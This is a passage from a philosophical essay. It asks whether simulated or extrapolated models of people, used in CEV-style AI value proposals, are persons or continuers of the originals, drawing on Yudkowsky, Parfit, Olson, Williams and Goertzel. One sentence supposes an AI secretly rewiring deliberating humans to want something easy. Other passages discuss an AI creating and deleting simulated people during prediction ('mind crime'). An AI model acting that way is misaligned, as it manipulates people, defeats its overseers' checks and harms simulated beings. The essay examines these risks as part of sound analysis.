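In his 2004 essay, Yudkowsky responds to readers who often asked what would happen if an AI could not model people without creating them. He says he can imagine people, at least roughly, without creating new ones in his head. He also argues that perfect simulation is impossible because random quantum events would make the copy and the original diverge. He concludes that the AI should look for general features of the outcome that it can predict with confidence, and that its simulations should not be sentient.

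This rule may make predictions about individuals less accurate, but he hopes that a whole population will still be predictable enough for "emergency first aid". Proposals built around one person cannot count on this, because if the AI may not simulate Cindy's day in detail, its errors about her have no larger population over which they might average out.

Yudkowsky also feared that the requirement could bias the results, or even stop the extrapolation from getting started. He doesn't say how the bias would arise, but it could happen if predicting what Fred would do in grief required a model that itself grieves. An AI forbidden to run such a model would predict his shopping well but his reaction to his brother's death badly, so the volition it extrapolated for him would lean towards matters he has little feeling about. Yudkowsky's example of a question the AI might be unable to extrapolate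 is what counts as a "sentient" simulation, which it would have to know to obey the rule. He put the problem off, writing "Ask me again about this problem in a year".

If the AI obeys the rule, extrapolated Fred has no experiences, so on most psychological views he cannot be Fred's continuer. This is not a problem for CEV, which uses the extrapolated self only for guidance. A designer who wanted a continuer, or who wanted the intermediate stages to be realised inside the computer, would have to break the rule.

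### Mind crime

The rule is meant to prevent what Bostrom calls "mind crime", meaning wrongs that an AI commits through its own internal computations, whatever it does to the outside world. *Superintelligence 12*, a set of reading-group notes on his book *Superintelligence*, summarises one of his examples, in which an AI simulates human beings to learn about their psychology and then quickly destroys them.

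An AI could harm simulated people without malice. To predict what people will do, it may test many hypotheses about them and discard those that fail. If each hypothesis is a detailed enough simulation, Yudkowsky points out, the AI is creating people "who die when they are disproven", possibly trillions of them. The number could exceed the human population because the AI may consider many versions of each person. This could happen even when the task isn't about psychology. In Arbital's example, an AI reading the directions on a toaster oven has a reason to model the mind of whoever wrote them.

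The same thing could happen in the proposals that rely on long deliberation. If the AI simulated a thousand of Cindy's days in full, and those simulations were people, each Cindy would remember a whole life but live only one more day. Christiano's modelled human would think for centuries and deliver a verdict, and the simulation would then end unless someone had arranged otherwise.

How bad this would be depends partly on what the simulated lives are like. Arbital suggests that the catastrophe might be less severe if the simulated beings could not feel pleasure or pain, though many people would still want to avoid creating and erasing them. It also raises the possibility of storing simulated people instead of discarding them, and of making sure they are happy. Storage might help if the wrong lies in ending a life, since someone could restart the simulation later, but it would not undo any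 suffering that had already happened.

Some people would accept these deaths. A participant in the reading group argued that a friendly AI would still count as a success if it caused them only until it was mature enough to see that this was wrong, because the benefits would be much larger than the harm. Yudkowsky grants that someone could say the future outweighs a few trillion accidental deaths, but he thinks anyone who would balk at killing a million people with a nuclear weapon should balk at this too.

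### Nonperson predicates

Yudkowsky's proposed safeguard is a nonperson predicate, a test that the AI would apply to a computation before running it. The test always returns 1 for a person and may return either 0 or 1 for anything else, so a result of 0 guarantees that the computation is not a person. The AI could have several such tests and run the computation if any of them returned 0.

The test may wrongly block any number of harmless programs, but it must never clear a program that contains a person. A test that always returns 1 meets this condition, but it would prevent the AI from running anything. A useful test would have to clear complicated programs, including some that model human beings well.

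In principle, this requires less than a full theory of consciousness. It is enough to recognise some things that are definitely not conscious while remaining confused about the rest. Yudkowsky suspects that in practice nobody can resolve only part of the confusion.

Arbital describes several obstacles. Even approving all models of gravity could be unsafe, because an enormous system of orbiting bodies could in principle work as a computer that runs a person. Banning particular methods of modelling people may also backfire, because the AI will look for the next best method, and whatever predicts people nearly as well is unusually likely to be conscious too.

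The test itself must also be harmless. Bogdan Butnaru, a commenter on the article, noted that if you run a program to ask whether it feels conscious, you have already done the harm by the time it answers. Other ways of analysing the program could create a person by accident, perhaps one the program would never have produced. You would need to check the test before using it, and then check the method you used to do so.

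Handing the problem to the AI runs into similar trouble. An extrapolating AI is supposed to answer questions like what humanity would say about personhood after thinking for a thousand years. But working out the answer to that question is unusually likely to involve simulating people, so you would already need the answer to ask it safely.

Yudkowsky admitted in 2008 that he had only trivial nonperson predicates. In the 2013 discussion of how to extrapolate a single person's wishes, he said he still had no good idea how to give a model values about conscious experiences without making the model conscious. He compared the problem to modelling things getting wet without modelling any water.

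### Identifying persons by conversation

A contributor to the forum LessWrong who went by Diego attempted a solution in *On What Selves Are*, part of a series of posts on CEV. He asks how to teach a machine to pick out the people whose volition it should extrapolate, without including pandas or families of ants. He doubts that selves share a single essence, and thinks they have a loose cluster of features, including language, goals and thoughts about the world. Because a conversation can, in his view, probe many of these at once, he proposes using the Turing test, in which a judge exchanges written messages with a hidden partner and decides whether it is human. A machine could act as the judge once it had reached human-level intelligence. Diego thinks this would provide the indicator of non-personhood that Yudkowsky had asked for.

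Commenters objected that a Turing test would misclassify some people as nonpersons. A child under six might fail, and so would an adult who didn't speak the judge's language. If the AI treated failure as proof that something wasn't a person, it would clear real people for deletion, which is the one mistake a nonperson predicate must never make. One commenter suggested using the test to identify people instead, arguing that it is reasonable to regard anything that passes a strict enough version as a person. Even this would be little use for checking simulations in advance, because a model has to be running before it can hold a conversation.

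Language models have since made passing the Turing test much weaker evidence of a person. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, analysed 1,023 games in which judges chatted for five minutes with a human and a machine at the same time and then said which was the human. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang, judges picked it as the human 73 per cent of the time, significantly more often than they picked the real human. Without those instructions, they picked it 36 per cent of the time. It seems unlikely that the instructions turned a non-person into a person. The judges' reasons suggest that the instructions made the model's style more convincing, because judges cited style and the flow of conversation far more often than knowledge or reasoning.

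The result does not seem to depend on English. *Cultural Competence in Context* (2026) preregistered the prediction that Finnish language and culture would give a model away. In 36 games, the judges' final verdicts were right in 17, wrong in 16 and undecided in three. *Who are you?* (Wellyanto, Isa and colleagues, 2026) adapts the test to models that imitate one named individual.

A five-minute chat is not a strict test, but a longer conversation would still be evidence only of how well something converses. When only humans could hold a conversation, it was reasonable to infer a person from a good one. Language models learn from human writing and from feedback on their answers, which now gives another explanation for fluent talk, including talk about one's feelings. Jones and Bergen describe the test as measuring "substitutability", whether a system can stand in for a real person without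 anyone noticing, and a replacement could do that.

### What research on AI consciousness can tell a judge

According to *What biology can, and cannot, tell us about conscious AI*, scientists broadly agree that current AI systems are not conscious but agree much less about why. The reason matters for future models because engineers may add a pattern of computation if that is all today's systems lack, but a better program will not help if they need a living body.

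*From cacophony to hierarchy* reviews the work of Butlin, Long and colleagues, who developed the best-known method for assessing particular systems, a checklist. In 2023 they drew 14 indicators of consciousness from several scientific theories. They concluded that no AI system was conscious at the time, but saw no obvious technical barrier to building one that had the indicators. In 2025 they argued that the method could also accommodate theories that reject computational functionalism.

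Such a checklist provides useful evidence about an unfamiliar system, but it cannot serve as a nonperson predicate, because a model with none of the 14 features could still be conscious if all the theories behind them were wrong. If Fred's brain has the computational features on the list, a faithful emulation of it should have them too, but a biological naturalist will reply that they are not enough for consciousness. *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism* leaves that dispute open. It treats neither sophisticated language nor the absence of biological tissue as decisive, and recommends studying a system's internal structure, including how it models itself and how it responds to interventions.

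Until somebody settles whether an emulation of Fred is a person, a sensible judge might assume that it is when deciding whether to delete it, because the serious mistake would be to delete a person. The same judge might refuse to assume this when deciding whether the original Fred can safely die and let the emulation carry on for him, because Fred could then die with nobody there to carry on.

Bostrom and Shulman think that an emulation can be conscious and that the person emulated can survive as the emulation, much as someone survives a coma by waking from it. The claim about survival needs a separate argument, because one could accept that an emulation of Fred is a person with all his memories and still believe that Fred died in the scanner.

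## Applying the psychological-continuity criteria

Suppose a scanner has destroyed Fred's brain, and a computer is now running a person who has Fred's memories and believes he is Fred. Fred is most likely to have survived if a psychological theory of identity is correct, because these theories make survival depend on links between mental states rather than on having the same body. The best-known of these theories is in Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984), and its definitions are exact enough to apply to a numerical model.

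### Parfit's definitions

The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that you are the same person as whoever had the experiences you now remember. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy retells Thomas Reid's objection, in which a boy steals apples and grows up to be a soldier. He still remembers the theft as an officer of forty, but by the time he is a general of eighty he has forgotten it, though he remembers being the officer. On Locke's view, the general is the same person as the officer and the officer is the same person as the boy, but the general is not the same person as the boy.

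In the chapter *What We Believe Ourselves to Be*, Parfit answers this by letting memories form a chain, which connects the general to the boy through the officer. He also counts links other than memory. An intention is linked to the later act that carries it out, and a person who keeps a belief, a desire or a character trait is linked to their earlier self.

Parfit then defines two relations. "Psychological connectedness is the holding of particular direct psychological connections." It comes in degrees, since a person today might have several thousand direct links to a person yesterday, or only one. "Psychological continuity is the holding of overlapping chains of strong connectedness." Parfit grants that nobody can plausibly say exactly how much connectedness is needed for it to be strong, but he proposes that it is enough if a person has, from one day to the next, at least half as many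 direct links as almost every actual person has.

Parfit needs continuity because identity is transitive and strong connectedness is not. He is strongly connected to himself yesterday, and was strongly connected then to himself the day before, but he has few direct links to himself twenty years ago, even though he is the same person.

On what Parfit calls the Psychological Criterion, a later person is the same as an earlier one if they are psychologically continuous, the continuity has the right kind of cause, and it has not branched to produce two such people at once. Parfit calls "psychological connectedness and/or psychological continuity, with the right kind of cause" "Relation R", and he argues that it, rather than identity, is what matters in survival. On this view, a model of Fred could fail the Psychological Criterion and still have some or all of what Fred should care about.

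### Fifty years, day by day or all at once

The numbers in this illustration are invented. Suppose that 10,000 direct links normally hold from one day to the next, so that strong connectedness needs 5,000. Fred has 10,000 memories, beliefs, intentions and traits. Each day he loses 0.01 per cent of what remains of this original stock, and he gains a new feature for every one he loses. Fifty years is about 18,262 days, so the number of original features left at the end is

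10,000 × 0.9999^18,262 ≈ 1,610,

or about 16 per cent. Yet on every one of those days Fred keeps at least 9,999 of the features he had the day before, nearly twice the threshold. The chain never breaks, and old Fred is continuous with young Fred. (The new features matter. If Fred only lost features and never gained any, he would have fewer than 5,000 of any kind after about nineteen years, and the daily count would fall below the threshold.)

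Suppose that an AI works out what Fred's mind would be like after fifty years and starts a model in that state tonight. The model has about 1,610 links to Fred as he was this morning. It needs 5,000, and there are no stages in between to form a chain, so it is not continuous with him. This is true even if the model is exactly like the man Fred would have become.

In a third version, the computer runs a simulated person through all 18,262 days, with each day's state of mind producing the next. This model ends up exactly like the one that jumped, but it has the chain of mental states in between. It meets the criteria if the first step, from Fred's brain into the computer, has the right kind of cause. The extrapolation Yudkowsky describes is like the jump because its intermediate stages are hypothetical. Christiano's 2012 definition could fit either version, depending on whether the AI runs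 the deliberation or only predicts its result.

Another defect of the jump is that the fifty-year state includes apparent memories of those fifty years, such as Fred sitting through lessons and losing arguments, although nobody had those experiences. In Parfit's example, surgeons copy some of Paul's memory traces into Jane's brain, and she seems to remember a flash of lightning over Venice, where she has never been. Parfit says that she quasi-remembers it, because somebody did see the lightning and her apparent memory depends on that experience in the right way. The jumping model's apparent memories of its education do not meet even this looser condition. They are delusions, though they may closely resemble the memories a real education would have left.

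Fost (2013), in *The Extended Self, Functional Constancy, and Personal Identity*, argues that identity over time rests on certain functions staying constant, and that step-by-step continuity is the wrong foundation. On this view, if the fifty-year model performs the functions that make Fred who he is, it should not matter whether the model developed gradually or overnight. But Fost also holds that no normative criterion determines which functions matter, so two judges could choose different functions and disagree about the same model.

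### How much continuity is worth

Parfit's threshold is lenient. In the illustration, Fred keeps more than half his original features for almost nineteen years. A model could therefore jump nearly seventeen years on each of three successive nights, keep about 5,440 links each time, and arrive at the fifty-year state without breaking the chain. Someone who lost exactly half their features every night would also pass, and after ten days would have about ten of the original 10,000 left. (The AI researcher Ben Goertzel asks for more than this, including that the changing mind can make sense of each step.)

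These cases would not be a problem for Parfit, because he does not think that continuity is all that matters. In one of his examples, two days from now you will remember only the experiences you have tomorrow. Continuity of memory would be preserved, but most people would be very sorry to lose all their earlier memories. Similarly, you could stop loving everyone you now love without any break in continuity, and you would have reason to regret it in advance. Parfit concludes that connectedness matters too. He knows of no argument that either relation matters more, so he assumes that neither does.

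This makes the verdict on the jump less severe. The model that jumped has the same 1,610 links to the original Fred as the model that lived through every day. The latter also has continuity and is closer to having what matters, but the model that jumped still has links to Fred that a stranger lacks.

A count of links also doesn't show whether losing them is bad. Parfit imagines that hypnosis rids him of his untidiness, his laziness, his fear of flying, his nicotine addiction and all memories of a wretched life. He would lose much of his connectedness and be glad of it. On his view, the value to you of your relation to a later person depends partly on how connected you are and partly on whether you think well of that person's features. Yudkowsky's clause about being "more the people we wished we were" relies on welcome changes like these. A fall from 10,000 links to 1,610 might be a great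 loss or mostly an improvement, depending on which links were lost.

Christiano's deliberator, who thinks for centuries, would be a much harder test of Parfit's view. At Fred's rate of change, less than one original feature would remain after about 250 years. Parfit describes people with everlasting bodies who change so slowly that their distinctive links last perhaps five hundred years before they end. Such people would still know how to talk and swim, but one who mentioned having explored the Himalayas long ago might remember nothing of the trip and share none of the explorer's plans. Parfit thinks these people are in one sense immortal but would still have good reason not to regard the whole stretch as a single life. If the deliberator's stages occur, the verdict comes from someone who is continuous with the person in the original brain record but may have no distinctive link to them.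 In that case, continuity would be the only basis for calling it that person's own verdict.

QACI has the opposite pattern. Each Cindy is strongly connected to the original, because none is more than a day from her. But the Cindys lack links to one another, since each starts from the same morning and learns of the earlier ones only through the file. Parfit describes a similar case from his own life. He had taken sleeping pills that erased his memory of the last stretch before sleep. If he solved a practical problem during that time, forming an intention was not enough, because he would wake up without it. He had to write himself a letter, as he would to another person, and he once found one under his razor.

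Parfit does not allow a chain of continuity to change direction in time, so it cannot link two Cindys by going back from the first to the morning they share and then forward to the second. Gustafsson (2020), in *Is Psychology What Matters in Survival?*, agrees that an account of what matters is implausible if it lets the chain run out of temporal order, but he also objects to the version that keeps the order.

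### What counts as the right kind of cause

Parfit uses an example to show why the cause of an apparent memory matters. A climber is knocked unconscious in a fall, and a companion later tells him what he shouted just before it. Years afterwards, the climber seems to remember hearing the shout. The apparent memory is accurate, but Parfit says it is not a real memory of the shout because it comes from the companion's story.

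The Psychological Criterion has three versions, which differ in what may cause psychological continuity. On the narrow version, only the normal cause counts, which for memory includes the continued existence of the brain. The wide version allows any reliable cause, and the widest allows any cause at all. In the simple Teletransporter story, where the machine destroys the traveller and builds one Replica on Mars, the narrow version implies that the traveller has died. The other two imply that he has arrived, because radio transmission is a reliable cause, though an unusual one.

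Under the narrow version, changes of character preserve continuity if someone brings them about deliberately or if they come naturally with age and experience, but radical and unwanted changes caused by tampering with the brain do not. An AI that edits a model of Fred to see what he would think without his hatred is tampering, but Fred wants that change, so it is not clearly the sort of case Parfit had in mind.

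Parfit thinks we need not choose between the versions of the criterion, because what matters is the effect. He compares the Replica with artificial eyes. If seeing requires the normal cause, someone who uses them may not strictly "see", but what they have is just as good. He thinks reliability does not matter either, since the few patients completely cured by a treatment that usually fails are as well as anybody could wish. One may slightly prefer to keep one's own brain, as one may prefer one's own wedding ring to an exact copy, but he thinks it would be irrational to care a great deal.

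In *Personal Identity, Substantial Change, and the Significance of Becoming*, Otsuka (2017) agrees that it can be rational to anticipate the experiences of somebody who is not you, such as a person who results from your division, but denies that it is rational to anticipate those of a replica.

### Scans, diaries and lucky guesses

Suppose an AI could build exactly the same model of Fred from a detailed scan of his brain, from everything he ever wrote, or by a fluke. The table shows which of these routes would count as the right kind of cause. The last column is for philosophers who think no causal link is necessary.

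| Source of the model | Normal cause only | Any reliable cause | Any cause | No cause needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brain scan | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A life's writings | No | Yes, for features the writings settle | Yes, for features that trace back to Fred | Yes |
| Lucky guess | No | No | Disputed | Yes |

The scan is the easiest case because each feature of the model depends on the matching feature of Fred. If Fred had never learned to swim, his brain would have been different, the scan would have recorded the difference, and the model would lack that skill.

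Writings can work in the same way, but only for what they reveal about Fred. Fred's diary mentions his brother's funeral because he was there, and the model seems to remember it because of the diary. But the diary does not record what the rain smelled like, so the AI fills that in from what it knows about rain and funerals. Even if it gets the smell right, the model's impression comes from other people's experiences. Suppose that the writings settle 3,000 of Fred's 10,000 features and the AI guesses the other 7,000 correctly from its knowledge of people like him. All 10,000 features would match, but on the wide version only 3,000 of the matches are links to Fred, which is below the threshold. An extraordinarily capable AI might do better if Fred's choice of words revealed far more about him than any human reader could notice. On the wide version, the information can come from a scanner or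 a diary, as long as the model would have been different if Fred had been.

So on the wide version, inference can be the right kind of cause for the features that the model shares with the Fred who existed. But it cannot supply intermediate stages that never occurred, so in the fifty-year jump even a perfect scan and a perfect prediction leave a gap in the chain.

Even people who accept Parfit's general approach disagree about the lucky guess, in which a person matches you only by chance. Loew, in *Boltzmannian Immortality*, describes Scott Campbell's view that a causal connection is not part of what matters. On this view, if a machine on Mars randomly assembled a person who happened to match you exactly, you would survive as that person. Brueckner and Buford (2013), in *Against Psychological Sequentialism*, criticise Campbell for dropping even the widest causal requirement.

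Loew argues that keeping the causal requirement makes less difference than one might expect. If the universe lasts forever, random motions of particles will almost certainly produce an exact duplicate of you long after your death. Whether that duplicate forms depends on an extremely delicate arrangement of particles. If the laws of physics are deterministic, changing any one of your thoughts today would slightly alter that arrangement, and the duplicate would almost certainly never form. Your thoughts are therefore among its causes, and you survive on the widest version of the criterion. Loew accepts that the position of a cup on your desk is a cause of the duplicate in the same sense, but does not regard this as an objection.

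"Any cause" seems too weak to meet the requirement illustrated by the climbing example. If you had not seen a white light before you died, the duplicate would not remember one, but only because the duplicate would not have existed. A model made from a scan would still have existed, but it would have remembered something else. This feature-by-feature dependence distinguishes a record of Fred from a coincidence, and a judge can check for it by asking how the AI got its information.

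### How practitioners regard emulation

Some people have a personal interest in whether a scan is good enough because they hope to be revived after biostasis, the long-term preservation of people for possible later revival. One proposed method is to scan the preserved brain and run an emulation of it. In *Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis*, McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues (2025) invited 46 people who work or have worked in the field to answer a questionnaire between April and June 2025, and 22 did. They asked respondents to imagine an optimal emulation of themselves, or of somebody they knew who had signed up for preservation.

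Of the 22 respondents, 16 (73 per cent) at least leaned towards expecting that this would be revival and allow continuity of experience. Thirteen of them mostly or fully expected it, and three leaned that way. Five respondents (23 per cent) at least leaned against, including four who mostly or fully expected that it would not be revival. One was unsure.

With 22 respondents, each person accounts for more than four percentage points. McKenzie and colleagues recruited them through professional networks and a biostasis conference, and warn that people who choose this work are likely to be optimistic about it. They also cite a larger survey of philosophers, in which 40.1 per cent said the Teletransporter would kill the person and 35.2 per cent said the person would survive. The practitioners' figures are better evidence of what people in the field hope for than of whether emulation preserves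 anyone. McKenzie and colleagues also asked only about an emulation that wakes up as the person was before the procedure, not one that wakes up fifty years wiser. Even if a scan can preserve a person, the wiser emulation could fail to be that person because no chain of psychological connections links the two.

One respondent pointed out that a faithful emulation of an enthusiast would be pleased to be an emulation, while a faithful emulation of a sceptic would be dismayed, so neither's testimony would be better evidence than a Replica's.

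### Olson and the human animal

The philosopher Eric Olson thinks that psychological theories are mistaken about what we are. You were once a fetus and then an infant, and an accident could leave you in a permanent vegetative state. If the fetus, the infant and the patient would all be you, then you can exist without any of the mental features that Parfit counts. Olson concludes that you are a biological organism, and that a later being is you only if it is the same organism. This view, called animalism, is influential, and *Personal Identity and the Self* (Madden, 2024) starts its survey of the current debate from it.

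If animalism is right, no model in a computer is Fred, whether it jumps fifty years or lives through every day of them. In *The Central Dogma Of Transhumanism*, Olson uses a story about Ludwig Wittgenstein to show how odd it is to think that such a model could be the person. Two societies have copies of a scan of Wittgenstein's brain from shortly before his death. The British society wants to question a replica, because it thinks the real man has suffered enough for philosophy. The Austrian society wants the real Wittgenstein back, to attract foreign visitors. There is surely a difference between a man and a copy of him, yet there seems to be nothing the Austrians should do differently, since both societies would load the same information into the same kind of computer.

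Parfit can reply that the societies are arguing over two descriptions of one event. Once they know how the scan works and how closely the new person resembles the old one, there is no further fact for them to discover about whether "he" is back. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, thinks uploading could work only on the more radical assumption that a mind is an abstract object, which can have many instances as a book can have many copies. He says the leading theories of identity assume the opposite. Parfit, too, thinks we could not regard ourselves as abstract entities, and remarks that a type of person can no more love anyone than the number nine can.

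The usual argument against animalism is the transplant case. Surgeons move your cerebrum into another body, and the person who wakes up has your memories, plans and character, while your old body lives on without thoughts. Most people believe you go with the cerebrum. An animalist has to hold that you are the unthinking body and that the other person is deluded. On this view, if you had committed a crime before the surgery, the person who remembers committing it would be innocent.

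Olson can accept much of this by separating identity from what we care about. Perhaps being the same animal makes Fred the same individual, while psychological links give him a reason to care about a later being. Then a model could have what matters in Fred's survival without being Fred, and it would still be a continuer. *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism* (2022) considers whether uploading might serve our interests just as well even if it could not move us into a computer. Animalism therefore counts against the claim that the model is Fred, but it does not by itself show that the model is a replacement.

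The biological criterion is also met in some cases that should worry a judge. In Christiano's later version, living people do the deliberating, and each remains the same animal throughout. This would be true even if the AI secretly rewired them to want something easy, a change that Christiano's hourly checks are supposed to catch.

Francescotti (2021) tries to combine the rival views. On his hybrid account, we are animals and can outlive our mental capacities, but we would go with our brain if it were transplanted, and we could survive the gradual replacement of most of our organic parts with inorganic ones. If that is right, being an animal now does not rule out becoming a machine later, at least through gradual replacement.

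### Williams and the fear of pain

Bernard Williams's argument against psychological theories appeals to fear. In Parfit's retelling, a surgeon is going to cause you terrible pain. While it lasts, he will flip a switch that removes your memories, then a second that makes you believe you are Napoleon and gives you apparent memories of his life, and then a third that gives you his character. It seems that knowing about any of these switches would not lead you to expect the pain to stop. Losing your memories and going mad are further things to dread. But at the end there is no psychological continuity between you and the person in pain. If that person is still you, your survival cannot consist in psychological continuity, and the obvious alternative is that it consists in the continued existence of your brain.

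The argument distinguishes two futures that Parfit's theory treats as very similar. In the first, surgeons gradually alter Fred's own brain until it has the psychology of his fifty-year-wiser self, and then hurt him. On Williams's view, Fred should fear this. In the second, a computer runs a model with that same psychology, day by day, and the model suffers. Fred may pity the model, but the pain will not be his.

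Parfit answers by turning Williams's single case into a long series of cases. In the first, the surgeon flips one small switch, and you lose a few memories and become slightly more bad-tempered. In the last, he flips all the switches. No single switch seems enough to end your existence, so it seems to follow that you survive even the last case. But the same reasoning applies to the body. Scientists could replace 1, 50 or 99 per cent of your cells with exact duplicates, and no small increase seems enough to kill you. By this reasoning, you would also survive total replacement, which Williams denies.

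Parfit then combines the two series. As the scientists replace more cells, the new ones are less like yours and more like Greta Garbo's, until at the far end they have destroyed you and built a copy of Garbo at thirty. Almost nobody thinks that person is you. So either there is a sharp line somewhere in the middle, or the question "Will it be me?" has no answer in the middle cases. No experiment could find such a line, because the people on either side of it would say much the same things. Parfit prefers the second view. On his view, if you knew exactly which cells and memories would remain, you would know everything there was to know about what would happen.

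The same reasoning applies to the threshold of 5,000 links. A model with 4,999 is hardly worse off than one with 5,001, and an institution that needs a yes or no will have to choose a cutoff. In a 1995 passage that Fost quotes, Parfit compares this to deciding that an audio system is still the same if the new parts cost less than half its original price. Such rulings may be useful, but they are "mere decisions".

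For many people this will not remove the fear. Parfit admits that if someone will be in agony tomorrow, it is hard to believe that the question of whether he himself will feel it might have no answer. His argument is strong against anyone who thinks there must always be a hidden yes or no, but weaker against someone who accepts borderline cases and still thinks the brain matters. Parfit replies that we single out the brain only because it carries our psychology, so it should not matter once it stops doing so. People who would still dread the surgeon after the third switch do not share that view of why the brain matters.

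### Schechtman and the story of a life

Marya Schechtman asks what makes an action, experience or trait truly someone's own. She thinks philosophers have concentrated on the wrong question, which is when a person at one time is the same as a person at another. On her narrative view, an action, experience or trait belongs to a person if it fits correctly into the story they tell of their own life. The story need not be written down, but it has to be accurate and make sense of what happened.

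An extrapolated Fred might do well at first. He can explain how a hunter-gatherer came to care about the code of a benevolent AI, and his account may be more coherent than most people's autobiographies. But if the AI inferred him in one step, the middle of his story is false, because the years of study that he says changed his mind never happened. He could instead say truthfully that he was a hunter until an AI calculated what he would later think and started a model in that state. But then the change is something that happened to him all at once, and it is much less clear that the new opinions are his. A model that had lived through the fifty years could explain each change by what came before it.

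The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives several objections to this view. A person's mind may be well unified even if they have never told themselves any story. Stories can also be wrong, and if we can tell a correct story from an incorrect one, the events must already belong together for some other reason. A psychological theorist will say they belong together because of the links that Parfit counts, which the story only describes.

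Perhaps the most serious objection, according to the encyclopedia, is that experiences must belong to one individual before anyone can gather them into the story of one life. When the model says "I used to hunt", the sentence may fit its story perfectly and still be false if the hunter was somebody else.

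## Applying the conditions for gradual transformation

Parfit's definition of continuity hardly limits how fast a person may change. Someone could lose half their memories, beliefs and traits every night and still meet it. Goertzel was more concerned about speed, because he expects people's minds to grow very quickly once they run on computers. He wanted to know when a mind that keeps improving itself stops being a version of the one it started as. He gave a provisional answer in *When Should Two Minds Be Considered Versions of One Another?*, a paper in the *Special Issue on Mind Uploading* of the International Journal of Machine Consciousness (2012). He wrote it partly for people who would like to grow, but only as fast as they can roughly understand the changes.

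### Comparing two minds

Goertzel represents a mind as a graph, a set of points with arrows between them. Each point is a state the mind can be in, and the number on each arrow is the probability of moving from one state to the next. Suppose that when Fred hears dogs barking, there is a 70 per cent chance that he thinks of strangers, and that when he thinks of strangers, there is a 50 per cent chance that he reaches for his spear. A series of arrows, such as these two, is a path. If each step depends only on the state before it, Fred will think of strangers and then reach for his spear 35 per cent of the times he hears barking.

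Parfit counts the memories and traits a person keeps, whereas Goertzel compares how one state of mind leads to another. Two people with the same memories could have very different graphs of these transitions if only one of them panicked at every noise.

To compare Fred with a later version of himself, one needs a way of translating paths in the first mind into paths in the second. Perhaps the later Fred lives in a town, where the doorbell makes him think of burglars and he checks the lock. The translation would pair barking with the doorbell and the spear with the lock. Call the translation F, the path from barking to strangers p, and the path from strangers to the spear q. Joining them gives the longer path pq. In category theory, a branch of mathematics that studies structures and the mappings between them, the main requirement for a "functor" is that

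F(pq) = F(p)F(q).

In other words, translating the whole path gives the same result as translating its two parts and then joining them. Real minds would never match exactly, so Goertzel uses an approximate functor, which only requires the two results to be close. He also weights the comparison by the mind's goals, so a change in the tunes Fred hums would count much less than a change in what he does when his child cries.

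Preserving how paths join up would be too easy a test on its own. A translation that sent all of Fred's thoughts to the same blank state would pass, because joining blank to blank gives blank, so a judge also has to compare the probabilities on the arrows.

Goertzel had used the same tool for a different purpose in *Mind-World Correspondence Principle* (2011), a blog post introducing a paper, where he proposed that a goal-weighted approximate functor relates an intelligent organism's mind to its world. He warned that the theory was still too abstract to guide engineering. Nobody can yet draw the graph of a human mind, so a judge can't measure anything with Goertzel's definition either, though it does make clear what a judge would need to measure.

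### Close and distant instances

If the mismatch between two minds is small, the later one is a close instance of the earlier one. Fred on Tuesday is a close instance of Fred on Monday. Fred at seventy may not be a close instance of Fred at twenty, but he is a distant instance if a series of minds links the two and each closely matches the one before.

Goertzel gives no threshold for a close match. Suppose, purely for illustration, that a judge sets the limit at 0.05 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that Fred's mind changes by 0.04 each year for 25 years. Every step passes. If the mismatches add up, the two ends may differ by as much as

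25 × 0.04 = 1.0,

which is as different as two minds can be on this scale. They may also differ by less, since Fred could become timid for a few years and then recover.

The result depends on how often the judge compares Fred with his earlier self. Comparisons every two years could give mismatches of 0.08, so he would fail. Monthly comparisons would give about 0.003, so he would pass even if the limit were ten times stricter. Any mind that changes without sudden jumps will pass if the judge compares it often enough. Requiring a series of close matches therefore rules out sudden jumps but doesn't limit how fast a mind can change.

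### Following the change as it happens

The speed limit comes from Goertzel's other condition, continuity of self, which requires a changing mind to model and make sense of its recent past and near future at each step. Goertzel summarised the idea nine years later in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* (2021), writing that a mind is in essence a single self if it changes slowly enough to understand its past, present and future as parts of a single self. He called this a "clear though obviously controversial solution".

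"Slowly" here is relative to how fast the changing mind runs. An upload that ran ten thousand times faster than a brain could live through a year of growth in under an hour and might still follow every step.

Goertzel contrasts gradual growth with becoming 1,000 times more intelligent overnight. Someone about to go through the overnight change cannot form much idea of who will wake up. The person who wakes may understand yesterday's self very well, as an adult understands a small child, but nobody followed the change as it happened. The same growth spread over many years could satisfy the condition if each version of the person had a fair idea of the next.

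The person must also understand the changes as they happen. The model that jumps fifty years fails this condition too, however well it explains its opinions, because nobody was making sense of those years as they supposedly passed.

Goertzel conjectures that growth in small enough steps will preserve continuity of self. Dementia gives some reason to doubt this, since a patient may change only slightly from one week to the next and still reach a point where she can no longer say where she came from or what is happening to her. Perhaps the conjecture holds only for minds that are keeping or improving their ability to model themselves. Until someone proves a version of it, a judge should check the two conditions separately.

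### Why the stages have to be real

Goertzel requires the intermediate minds in a gradual transformation to exist in reality. Without this requirement, everyone would be a distant instance of everyone else. One could write down the graphs of Fred and any other person, then change one number at a time until the first graph became the second, and each mind on the resulting list would closely match the one before it.

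Every intermediate stage could exist without any gradual transformation taking place. An AI that tests enormous numbers of hypotheses about people might happen to simulate every mind between Fred and the inspector, in no particular order and on different computers, without any of them turning into another. Goertzel's later summary describes a single mind that changes, which suggests that each stage has to develop from the previous one, and a judge should require this.

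The fifty-year jump fails Goertzel's conditions, however accurate the prediction. Christiano's 2012 deliberator could meet them if the AI ran the deliberation and the person kept track of how they were changing. His later version, with living people, meets them most easily. In QACI, every Cindy is a close instance of the original, but the growth happens in the notes, which Goertzel's conditions don't cover because they apply to minds.

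### The conflict with non-sentient simulation

Yudkowsky wanted his AI to extrapolate people without running simulations that were themselves people. Under Goertzel's conditions, Fred's extrapolated self is a distant instance of Fred only if the AI runs the stages between them in enough detail for them to be stages of Fred's mind. But running them in that detail may create the simulated people that Yudkowsky hoped to avoid, a difficulty that neither man points out.

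Continuity of self makes the second outcome more likely, because each stage would need a working model of itself, including its past and its prospects. In his 2021 paper, Goertzel lists six features that he expects to find in human-like consciousness, and one of them is a connection between what a system is attending to and its model of itself. A simulation that met his condition on identity would already have much of what this feature requires. (Goertzel himself leans towards panpsychism, the view that everything is conscious to some extent, so he would ask whether the simulation's consciousness was human-like.)

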